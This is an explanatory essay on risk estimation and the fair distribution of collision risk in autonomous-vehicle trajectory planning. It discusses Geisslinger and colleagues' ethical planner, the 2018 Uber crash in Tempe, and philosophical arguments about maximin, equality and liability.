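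*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) applies this definition to driving. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to a person, where harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A 2% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 is therefore a risk of 0.01. The software calculates this risk for every road user under every candidate trajectory before comparing risks across people. It cannot require a risk of zero, because the vehicle would then never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

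### Estimating harm

The planner has to estimate harm many times a second, so the model uses only a few inputs. The first step is to work out how much each party's velocity would change in the collision. For party A, hit by party B, the formula is:

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 · v(A) · v(B) · cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the parties approach each other. The fraction in front is B's share of the combined mass, so the lighter party undergoes the larger change. The formula follows from conservation of momentum if the two parties move together after the impact.

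Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s (22 mph) hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle and is riding at 5 m/s. They meet at right angles, so the cosine is zero and the closing speed is the square root of 125, or 11.2 m/s. The cyclist's speed change is the closing speed multiplied by the car's 94% share of the combined mass, or 10.5 m/s. The car's own speed changes by 0.6 m/s, which its passengers would barely feel.

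The second step turns the speed change into harm with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c(area)))

The constants set where the curve rises and how steeply, and the last one depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted them to NHTSA crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. With values invented for illustration (c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.5 and no adjustment for area), the cyclist's harm is 0.57. If the car were travelling at 7 m/s instead, it would be 0.28. Slowing down by less than a third halves the harm and also gives everyone more time to avoid the collision.

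The physics is crude, because a cyclist doesn't stick to the car and may hit the windscreen and then the road. Fitting the curve to real injuries corrects for some of this. But NHTSA's sample comes from crashes that the police recorded, which seldom include a cyclist who gets up and rides home, so the curve probably overstates the harm of gentle collisions.

### What a single number leaves out

The curve gives the probability that a person in a collision suffers an injury of grade 3 or higher on a medical scale that runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (the most severe). A broken thigh bone is typically a 3. A harm of 0.57 means a 57% chance of an injury at least that serious if there is a collision, and multiplying it by the probability of a collision gives the person's overall chance of such an injury. The model treats all injuries of grade 3 or higher the same.

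Geisslinger and colleagues say that they deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong injury, but their planner treats the two as equal, which is itself a judgement. If two trajectories carry the same chance of serious injury, the planner does not favour the one with fewer expected deaths. Ranking death against lifelong injury would require a scale for how bad it is to live with a disability, and the team rejects quality-of-life measures, along with age and gender. This is a respectable reason for not ranking paralysis against death, but a poor one for treating a fracture that heals as equal to either.

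A finer scale would raise a different problem. Suppose death counts as 1 and a bruise as 0.001. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone then carries the same risk as a certain bruise, and most people would choose the bruise. One explanation is that people dislike risking their lives and would accept a somewhat worse average outcome to avoid it.

That explanation is weaker for a fleet. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) argues that it can matter a great deal whether one considers risky choices singly or in aggregate. If a fleet faces this choice a million times, one policy causes a million bruises and the other about a thousand deaths, give or take a few dozen, so hardly any gamble is left. Anyone who still prefers the bruises must think that a death is worse than a thousand bruises, and can express that by giving a bruise a lower number while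 still multiplying harm by probability.

Multiplying the probability of harm by its severity is incompatible with the view that no number of bruises could outweigh a death. A planner that followed this view would accept any amount of minor injury to reduce the chance of a death by one in a billion. Since every car journey carries some chance of death, the planner would do little besides minimise that chance. Geisslinger and colleagues take a middle course. They keep the product of probability and severity but add a separate term to the cost function for the worst injury a trajectory could cause, however unlikely.

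The software also loses information by reducing a trajectory's changing collision risk to its highest value, which ignores how long the risk lasts. Adding up the risks from each moment would also be wrong, because they are not independent. A cyclist who is going to swerve, for example, may be a danger throughout the same second. Suppose the risk to a cyclist is 1% in each second that a car is beside her. A car that passes in one second and a car that stays there for four both score 1%. If the seconds were fully independent, the second car's figure would be 3.9%. Its true risk is between 1% and 3.9%, and using the maximum always gives the lowest value in that range. A penalty for delay will often make the car pass quickly anyway, but the penalty is there for the passengers' sake, and it has no such effect when the traffic ahead is slow.

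The most basic doubt about calculating expected harm is whether anyone knows the probabilities. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that probabilities are clearly known only in textbook cases such as fair dice. In real life, a precise figure is usually a deliberate simplification. Engineers have older protections that work without such figures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They build bridges to bear two or three times the expected load, and they install several safety barriers so that if one fails, another may hold. The barriers help only if they are independent, since a single fire can destroy three safety valves in the same hall.

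### Detection thresholds

Before a planner can estimate the risk to a person, the car has to detect them. A perception network gives each object a score, such as 0.3 for "pedestrian", and the car treats the object as a pedestrian if the score is above a threshold. For a given network, lowering the threshold means the car misses fewer people but brakes more often for shadows, and raising it does the reverse.

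Expected harm offers a way to set the probability threshold for braking. Suppose that sudden braking carries a risk of 0.002, mainly to people in the car behind, and that failing to brake for a real pedestrian would cause a harm of 0.5. Braking is the less harmful choice once the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.002 divided by 0.5, which is 0.4%. A seemingly neutral threshold of 50% would be right only if sudden braking carried a risk of 0.25.

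A car that braked hard at a 0.4% probability of an obstacle would be intolerable to ride in, because at that probability there would be no obstacle 249 times in 250. It could instead ease off the accelerator at a low probability and brake hard at a high one. The planner can't do this if it receives only a yes-or-no label.

Hansson explains why no threshold can be purely technical. He might check a revolver carefully and say he knows it is unloaded, yet reasonably refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. The evidence is the same, but being wrong could now kill him. People must treat many uncertain things as settled to act at all, but what they can safely treat as settled depends on the stakes. Likewise, how confident a vehicle should be before it labels something "not a pedestrian" depends on the harm an error could cause. A network that gives some groups of people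 lower scores will also miss them more often at the same threshold.

### Passing uncertainty to the planner

McAllister, Gal and colleagues proposed in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) that no stage of the driving system should discard its uncertainty. They cite the first death in a car with an assisted driving system, in which the perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for the bright sky. The software passed that error to the motion planner as fact.

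Their example is a car approaching a junction while an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. The perception network fails to see that the other car is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network gives a 30% chance that the car is in the turning lane, and that cars there turn 80% of the time and cars elsewhere 2% of the time. If the network passes on only its best guess, "not in the turning lane", the planner works with a 2% chance of a turn. If the network makes the same error but passes on its probabilities, the planner calculates 0.3 × 0.8 plus 0.7 × 0.02, or about 25%, and slows down.

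The proposal distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty in the data comes from the scene itself, such as an overexposed image or a featureless wall, and more training examples won't make that image clearer. Uncertainty in the model comes from unfamiliarity. A network that has seen few people pushing bicycles may have several equally good ways to interpret one. Both kinds of uncertainty are reasons for caution on the road, but a developer can fix only the second by collecting data.

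An ordinary network's output does not include the second kind of uncertainty. Bayesian deep learning, which McAllister and colleagues recommend, treats the network's internal numbers as uncertain too. A practical approximation is to run the same image through the network several times, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off. Uncertainty about the interpretation is fairly low if the answers agree, and high if one run gives "bicycle", another "vehicle" and a third "pedestrian". The spread of answers becomes part of the output.

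A planner with this information can also act to reduce its uncertainty. A 2015 Google patent describes a car stopped behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the next lane would reveal the light, at a small risk of hitting a car the sensors had missed.

McAllister and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Running the model repeatedly takes time that a moving car may not have. The approximations can understate the model's uncertainty, so developers need to test whether events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Even accurate uncertainty estimates can leave a car unable to proceed, because the places where other road users might be in three to ten seconds can cover the whole road. To address this, they suggest predicting other road users' movements together with the car's own, since people react to what the car does.

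Part of the proposal has since become common practice through end-to-end systems. These need no hard label between perception and planning, so evidence that a car may be turning can influence the trajectory. But they need not express that evidence as a probability that anyone can check. The software of Geisslinger and colleagues uses explicit probabilities only for where road users will go next, and assumes that perception has identified them correctly. In *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) reviewed American crash and disengagement reports and identified perception and classification errors as the main type of technical failure. They recommend planning that takes uncertainty into account and braking when classification confidence is low, much as McAllister and colleagues did nine years earlier.

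### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first person to die in a collision with an automated test vehicle. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one employee behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software registered:

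| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
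| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, and she was walking steadily across the road throughout. The software never predicted her path because, whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and used a default prediction for the new label. By default, vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and unknown objects would stay where they were. Pedestrians had no default goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect that some people would.

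The changing labels were evidence that the software had not reliably identified the object. If the software had kept even a 10% probability that the object was a person crossing the road, the expected harm of continuing at 45 mph would have far exceeded that of slowing down. Instead, it treated each label as certain until the next one replaced it.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, by design, took no action for one second. This delay, which Uber called "action suppression", gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, though no alert told her to. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. The worry had some basis, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, although the NTSB does not say that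 needless braking caused them. But a car at that speed covers almost 20 metres in a second, so the delay reduced the risk from unnecessary braking while increasing the risk to anyone who was actually in the road.

Once the second was up, the software would brake to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. This amounts to a harm scale with only two values, collision and no collision, on which hitting someone at 39 mph is no worse than hitting her at 20. On any curve like that of Geisslinger and colleagues, braking hard is worthwhile even when it can't prevent a crash, because a slower impact does less harm.

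The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how these rules affected the impact speed. About 22 metres remained when the software recognised the emergency, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Reaching full permitted force took 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. With the quicker build-up that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

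Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving because the radars of the Volvo and Uber systems could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. This removed an independent safeguard, and Uber relied on the operator instead. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

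According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed its software after the crash to keep an object's history when its label changed, removed the one-second delay, and let the car brake hard even if it could only soften the impact. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. When Uber replayed the sensor data, the new software identified a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, which is weak evidence of how the software would perform on a 45 mph road.

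The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down for most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found she was streaming a television show on her phone, but her lawyers said she was reading work messages on another device. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the main cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, so no criminal court examined its decision to delay the brakes.

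## Fair distribution of risk among road users

Once a planner has estimated the risk to each person from each candidate trajectory, it must choose between trajectories that distribute the risk differently. Suppose a car is driving with a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left increases the risk to the car's passengers, because the lorry is much heavier, while moving right increases the risk to the cyclist. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) uses this scene to introduce the problem. Geisslinger notes that passengers tend to prefer cars that prioritise their safety, which gives manufacturers an incentive to keep the car away from the lorry even if this puts the cyclist at greater risk.

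Most writers on the subject expect automated vehicles to reduce deaths and injuries overall. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that a fair distribution of risk matters as well as a lower total. If a fleet halved road deaths by saving people in cars but killed more cyclists than human drivers did, cyclists would have a reasonable complaint.

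### Three rules and three people

The lowest-total rule selects the trajectory with the smallest sum of everyone's risks. Averaging the risks gives the same ranking if every trajectory involves the same people. The equality rule selects the trajectory with the smallest average difference in risk across all pairs of people. The maximin rule considers only the person who fares worst on each trajectory and selects the trajectory on which that person fares least badly.

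Suppose a car can pass a cyclist inside its lane (trajectory A) or over the centre line (trajectory B). The risks are invented and far higher than in normal traffic:

| | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average gap | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | **0.023** | 0.027 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.027 | **0.007** | **0.03** |

The lowest-total rule selects A because its risks add up to 0.07, while those of B add up to 0.08. The equality rule selects B because no gap between its risks exceeds 0.01, while two of the gaps under A are 0.04 and the third is zero. Maximin also selects B if "worst" means the highest risk.

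"Worst" can also mean the most severe possible injury, whatever its probability. Suppose the worst injury under A is to the cyclist, with a harm of 0.5, and the worst under B comes from a head-on collision, with a harm of 0.75. Maximin now selects A. Both versions appear under the same name in work on automated vehicles.

Each rule gives bad answers in some cases, and Geisslinger constructs an example for each. In the first example, one option gives one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm and leaves another person safe. The other option gives both people a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. The lowest-total rule selects the first option because its total risk is 0.5 rather than 0.6, and so puts all the risk on one person.

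The equality rule does worse. It ranks an outcome where two people are certain to suffer the greatest harm above one where the first faces a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1 and the second faces none. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, because the rule can favour making some people worse off even when nobody benefits.

His example against the worst-harm version of maximin is less convincing. The rule requires choosing guaranteed harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of the greatest harm for each person, and many people would agree with that choice. The fault is clearer when probabilities are small, because the rule would also require a guaranteed harm of 0.6 to everyone involved to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.7.

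### Leben's algorithm

The American philosopher John Rawls brought maximin into ethics. He thought that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own position in it would protect themselves against ending up at the bottom. The philosopher Derek Leben applied this to unavoidable collisions in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each possible action, then works out which action a self-interested person would agree to from a fair bargaining position, not knowing whether she was the passenger or the pedestrian. Like Rawls, Leben assumes she would use maximin, so the car selects the action under which the lowest survival probability is highest.

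If braking gives the pedestrian a 40% chance of survival and the passenger 99%, while swerving gives them 80% and 70%, the car swerves, because the lower of the two chances is then 70% instead of 40%. It makes no difference that the passenger is the customer. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben bases this approach on the view that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of how self-interested beings can cooperate. He thinks engineers should work on that problem directly instead of imitating human moral psychology.

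Geoff Keeling rejects Leben's answer in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). Geisslinger's dissertation records two objections from the literature. The first is that the algorithm gives too much weight to whoever is worst off. Suppose one action gives one person a 50% chance of survival and ten others a 99% chance each, while another gives all eleven a 51% chance. Maximin requires the second action, which improves one person's chances by one percentage point but raises the expected number of deaths from 0.6 to 5.4.

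These numbers also weaken the bargaining argument. A self-interested person with an equal chance of being any of the eleven would have a 95% chance of survival under the first action and 51% under the second, so she would choose the first. The economist John Harsanyi argued similarly against Rawls that people behind a veil of ignorance would maximise average utility. Rawls avoided that conclusion by stipulating that they know nothing about their odds of occupying each position. That stipulation is easier to defend for the choice of a constitution than for a collision, where the odds can be calculated from the number of people the car has detected.

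The other objection is that survival probability is too narrow a measure of expected harm because it leaves out how likely a collision is. One person might have a 10% chance of a fatal collision and otherwise go unhurt. Another might be certain to be hit, with a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of living with a serious injury. Both have a 90% chance of survival, so the algorithm treats them alike.

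### A planner that combines the rules

Geisslinger and colleagues' open-source planner combines all three rules with an upper limit on risk and a discount for responsibility. It works in four steps, which it is meant to repeat ten times a second.

The software first generates candidate trajectories by varying the speed and sideways position that the car should reach in two seconds, and joining each combination to the car's current state with a smooth curve. A neural network predicts how everyone else will move from up to two seconds of their past positions, the vehicles around them and an image of the map. For every tenth of a second, the network gives each road user's most likely position and a spread of probability around it. The probability of a collision is roughly the part of that spread that falls within the space the car would occupy. The risk is this probability multiplied by the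 harm.

The second step sorts the candidates into four levels of validity:

1. Valid.
2. Invalid because somebody's risk exceeds the maximum acceptable risk.
3. Invalid because the planned path itself leads to a collision.
4. Physically impossible.

The third step uses a cost function to score only the candidates in the highest non-empty level. The function adds up terms for risk, comfort and mobility (getting to the destination quickly) if valid trajectories exist, but counts only risk if none do. In the last step, the car starts on the trajectory with the lowest score.

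The cost of risk is a weighted sum:

risk cost = w(B) × average risk + w(E) × average gap + w(M) × (worst harm)^γ − w(B) × responsibility discount

The weights w set the influence of the lowest-total rule (B, for the paper's "Bayes principle"), the equality rule (E) and maximin (M). The maximin term ignores probability, so without a correction it would be much larger than the other two. The exponent γ shrinks it, because harm is never more than 1 and raising it to a high power gives a much smaller number.

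This exponent deserves as much scrutiny as the weights, because rules with equal weights can still have unequal influence. If every rule in the example of the three people has a weight of 1 and responsibility is left out, the first two terms add up to 0.050 for A and 0.033 for B. With γ at 10, the maximin term adds 0.001 to A and 0.056 to B, so A has the lower total and is chosen. With γ at 20, it adds almost nothing to A and 0.003 to B, so B is chosen. Geisslinger describes γ as an empirical factor that brings the maximin term into a similar range to the others, but in this example it also determines whether the cyclist's risk is 0.05 or 0.03.

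The responsibility discount makes a person's risk count for less if that person is responsible for the danger. The software works out the area each road user can physically and legally reach. If a cyclist rides through a red light and a collision would happen outside her area, the software treats her as responsible. A driver who runs into the car in front is also responsible. People in motor vehicles receive a small discount however they behave, because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic. The discount r lies between 0 and 1 but never reaches 1, since the planner would then partly disregard the person. At 0.5, a person's risk should count for half in the average.

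The formula that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in 2022 does not achieve this. It divides each person's risk by the number of people to get an average, but it does not divide the discount in the same way. With three people present, a cyclist's risk of 0.05 adds 0.017 to the average, and a discount of 0.5 subtracts 0.025. On these two terms alone, a maneuver would score better if it put her at greater risk. In his dissertation, Geisslinger warns against such a result, which would amount to punishing her, and divides the discount by the number of people as well.

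### The maximum acceptable risk

The limit on risk differs from the weighted sum because a benefit to other people can't outweigh it. If the limit were 0.04 in the example, the cyclist's risk of 0.05 would make A invalid, and the car would have to take B despite its higher total. If the limit were 0.02, neither trajectory would be valid, and the car would choose between them on risk alone. For most road users, the planner compares the limit with the risk of a collision with the car, but for the car's occupants it uses the combined risks from everyone nearby.

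A limit of this kind lets deontologists say which risks violate a person's rights. But the planner may exceed the limit when it finds no alternative. The limit also applies to one plan at a time, so it doesn't restrict the total risk a cyclist accumulates over a day from hundreds of cars that each stay just below it.

Geisslinger shows the effect with a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a risk limit, the car overtakes, because the mobility cost grows as its speed falls further below the target, and the planner accepts more risk to reduce it. With a limit of one in ten million, the same car stays behind the scooter, even without a specific rule about overtaking. With a horizon of one second instead of two, the planner could not properly assess the danger of overtaking.

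Geisslinger and colleagues do not say what the limit should be, but suggest the safety of human drivers as a first indication. They point out that speed limits and safe-distance rules already imply some acceptable level of risk.

### What 2,000 simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic scenes. Some scenarios reproduce recorded traffic in the United States, Europe and China, and others were made by hand to be dangerous. The researchers gave the three rules equal weights, only as an example, and compared the planner with two others, a "selfish" one that minimised only the risk to its own vehicle and a "standard" one that ignored risk.

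Among the 100 highest risks in each case, both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the mixed one left the car's own risk about the same and markedly lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The simulated collisions gave weaker evidence of a benefit to others, because total harm to people outside the car was similar under the mixed and selfish planners.

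Geisslinger later repeated the test with weights of 0.53 for the lowest total, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. These were averages from an online survey of 247 people, most of them men in their twenties. He also ran each rule alone. The table adds up the harm, on the scale from 0 to 1, from all the collisions in the 2,000 scenarios:

| Planner | Own vehicle | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists (part of "all other") | Total |
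|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Mixed | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The mixed planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half compared with the selfish one, from 3.41 to 1.50, while harm to its own vehicle rose by 0.51. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated vehicle, but harm also shifted to people in other vehicles. They are the main group left after subtracting pedestrians and cyclists from the table's "all other road users", and harm to this remainder rose from 3.16 to 4.23, about twice the increase for the automated vehicle.

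The lowest-total planner protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well as the mixture (1.58 against 1.50) and caused slightly less harm overall. Most of the improvement over the selfish planner therefore came from counting other people's risk at all, and little from the equality and maximin terms.

Used alone, the equality rule was the best for pedestrians and cyclists. Compared with the lowest-total rule, it caused 0.69 less harm to them but 5.42 more to the automated vehicle. Some of this may be levelling down. Maximin did badly for everyone, including the vulnerable people it might seem designed to protect. This is probably because the version tested ignores probability, so the planner avoids remote chances of severe injury by accepting likelier collisions that are only a little less severe. The result counts against this version of maximin but not against Leben's, which uses probabilities.

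The limit on risk had a larger effect than the choice between the mixed and selfish planners. Adding a limit of one in 100,000 to the mixed planner cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, with little change in how the harm was divided. A limit ten times stricter raised total harm again, to 12.73. In real traffic, a car that accepts less risk would drive more slowly or stop, but in these simulations that could cause collisions because other road users didn't react to the car.

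Other road users in the tests followed fixed paths and would slowly drive into the back of a stationary car, so avoiding a collision was always up to the automated vehicle. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore did not test the responsibility discount, and it remains unknown how the planner would treat a cyclist who runs a red light.

The numbers also rest on few serious collisions. No collision can score more than 1, so two could produce a total of 1.50. A different outcome in one scenario could reverse the order of the mixed and lowest-total planners. The scenarios also do not represent normal driving. In a 2023 competition on CommonRoad scenes, the winning planners solved 36% of them in one phase and 50% in another.

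Geisslinger reports that the mixed and selfish planners usually chose nearly the same path, and that the differences became clear only when he added up the results. In some scenarios, however, the three rules led to positions more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. Someone watching a single car might never notice whether it used the selfish rule, so fleet-wide figures are much better evidence of the rule in use than footage of individual journeys.

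The planner also did not control a real car in these tests. The prototype needs about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory on one laptop processor core, so 100 candidates take more than a quarter of a second, which is too slow to produce ten plans a second. Faster code and parallel processing could reduce this time. Almost all the extra time goes into estimating the risks, and the ethical formulas account for about 0.1% of it.

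### Whether the principles can be mixed

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair objected to the planner. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues summarise the criticism in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026): the planner takes some principles out of context, and these principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

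The principles do conflict in the three-person example, where the lowest-total rule favours A and the equality rule favours B. This is not a defect in itself, because a cost function is meant to settle conflicts between aims such as speed and safety. The objection that the principles have been taken out of context is more serious. Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society and people's prospects over whole lives, not for two seconds of driving. Utilitarians, for whom only the total matters in itself, have no reason to add an equality term. A principle removed from its theory loses the arguments that supported it, so the planner's designers have to supply new ones.

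In his dissertation, submitted in October 2023, Geisslinger defends the mixture of principles in general terms. He writes that philosophers look for complete and internally consistent theories while engineers try to improve on what exists, and he presents the planner as a first suggestion. He also argues that each rule alone leads to unacceptable choices, and he cites an EU expert group that recommended several shared principles. Franziska Poszler, his co-author on the planner, also includes a mix of principles in the decision model of her dissertation, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024).

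The defence succeeds against the demand for a single theory. Many philosophers believe that several moral considerations matter independently, with no principle to rank them, and a weighted sum is one way to represent that view. For 81% of the survey's participants, some set of weights could reproduce all nine of their answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. But this shows only that most people's choices are compatible with some weighted sum, and different people needed very different weights.

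The appeal to improvement is weaker, because it depends on how improvement is measured. The lowest-total planner did better than the mixture on total harm, and the equality planner did better than the mixture on harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Anyone who prefers the mixture has to explain why its compromise is fairer, and it isn't enough to say that each of its parts has a respectable origin.

The weights can also change the result. With γ at 20 and equal weights, the car in the three-person example selects B, which leaves the cyclist with a risk of 0.03. With the survey weights, it selects A, which has a lower weighted score (0.0156, against 0.0160 for B) but leaves her with a risk of 0.05. Two teams with different weights could both say they had implemented the lowest total, equality and maximin, yet build cars that pass her differently.

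### Risk from each road user's side

Suppose an automated car overtakes a slower one, moves through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The automated car's planner may rate the move as safe because it has tracked the other vehicle throughout, but the other driver has not seen the car coming. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that a planner should therefore estimate risk from each road user's perspective.

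They identify two ways in which risk can be unequal. A collision may injure one party more than the other, and one party may know less about what the other will do. They claim that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner accounts for neither. The first criticism is unfair, since the planner's harm model gives a cyclist a far higher harm than the driver who hits her. The second is correct, because the planner considers only the automated car's information about other road users, not their information about the car.

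Their planner can minimise three versions of risk. The egoistic version counts risk from the automated vehicle's perspective, the altruistic version counts it from the perspective of everyone else, and the collective version averages the two. In every case, the planner is also designed to keep the car close to its intended path and speed. To estimate risk from another driver's perspective, it uses the car's planned trajectory as that driver's best guess of where the car will go, with some uncertainty around it. Models that could estimate this uncertainty are at an early stage, so the team set it by hand to low, moderate or high.

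The evaluation used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic, and 65 recorded on a US highway. Each scenario ran seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the other two, to cover the levels of uncertainty. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the vehicle's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%.

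These percentages have different baselines, so one should not be subtracted from the other. The team also compared combined risk directly, and the collective planner matched or beat the egoistic one on every measure. That ranking follows partly from the collective planner's design, since it minimises the same kind of combined risk that the comparison uses. The more informative result is that the vehicle had to take on only a little extra risk to give others a noticeable benefit.

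The purely altruistic planner had the worst combined risk. It put its own vehicle in considerable danger without consistently reducing the risk to others much below the level that the collective planner achieved. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

| Option | Own risk | Others' risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic choice | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Collective choice | 2 | 5 | 7 |
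| Altruistic choice | 12 | 4 | 16 |

The first step away from egoism adds one unit of risk for the passengers and removes five for the others, while the second adds ten for the passengers and removes only one for the others. An altruistic planner still takes the second step because its formula gives the passengers' risk no weight. At the T-junctions, the altruistic car also travelled a shorter distance than the collective car and on average came closer to the nearest vehicle. It stopped to let others through, and waiting near traffic that never adjusts is not necessarily safe.

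A car that considers other drivers can still drive assertively. In one merging scene, the car using the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when the other drivers were fairly certain what it would do. When they were less certain, it slowed down and took a larger gap behind them. Tolksdorf and colleagues see this as desirable, since a car should be more careful when its movements might surprise people.

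The experiment could not test the main reason for such care, which is that a surprised driver may brake or swerve and hit somebody else. As in the tests of the Munich planner, the other vehicles followed fixed paths whatever the automated car did, so their drivers' uncertainty affected the automated car's calculations but not their own driving.

In real traffic, the results could be better or worse for the car's passengers. Some drivers would brake for a car edging into a junction, which would reduce the risk its passengers bear for the sake of others. Other drivers might learn that such cars always give way and start pushing in front of them, which would leave the passengers with more risk and delay than any of the 683 scenarios could show.

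## Fault and consent as reasons to shift risk

A driver who pushes in front of an automated car because it always gives way creates a danger that the car's passengers did nothing to cause. The lowest-total, equality and maximin rules would still count the risk to the driver the same way as the risk to the passengers. Geisslinger and colleagues give less weight to the risk to people responsible for a danger, partly to discourage pedestrians from running in front of cars they know will stop.

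The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), defends this kind of discount with two cases. In the first, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can't stop in time, so she must either hit them or steer onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer towards the man, even though doing so would endanger one person instead of three, because he should not have to suffer for the students' fun.

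In the second case, the three are marathon runners. Misleading signs have sent them the wrong way, and they jump over a barrier believing the road is closed to traffic. Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the one person on the footpath. The runners create the same danger as the students, but they could not have known it.

On his account, people are responsible for a risky situation if they were in a position to know that their action might create one, had an alternative that would not have burdened them or others too much, and acted voluntarily. They are then "liable", meaning that they have lost the right not to be harmed in this way. They need not deserve the harm or be to blame for anything. A driver who can direct the danger should normally direct it towards those who are liable, ideally in proportion to their responsibility. If nobody is liable, the driver should minimise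 serious harm.

Kauppinen defends this on contractualist grounds. Anyone can object to a principle that exposes them to injury, but the objection is weaker if they could easily have avoided the danger. On his view, the right choice in the example of the three pedestrians and the road worker therefore depends on why the pedestrians ran into the road, whereas D'Amato and colleagues would protect the worker whatever the pedestrians' reason.

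### Passengers and makers

Kauppinen applies the argument to a man called Jerry, who maintains his automated car well. A freak event sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or go into a ravine with Jerry inside, and either would probably kill or gravely injure someone. Jerry chose to travel in a heavy machine that he knew could endanger others, while Janey did nothing that carries a noticeable risk, so he is slightly liable and she is not. The programmer has no special duty to either of them, so the car should favour Janey.

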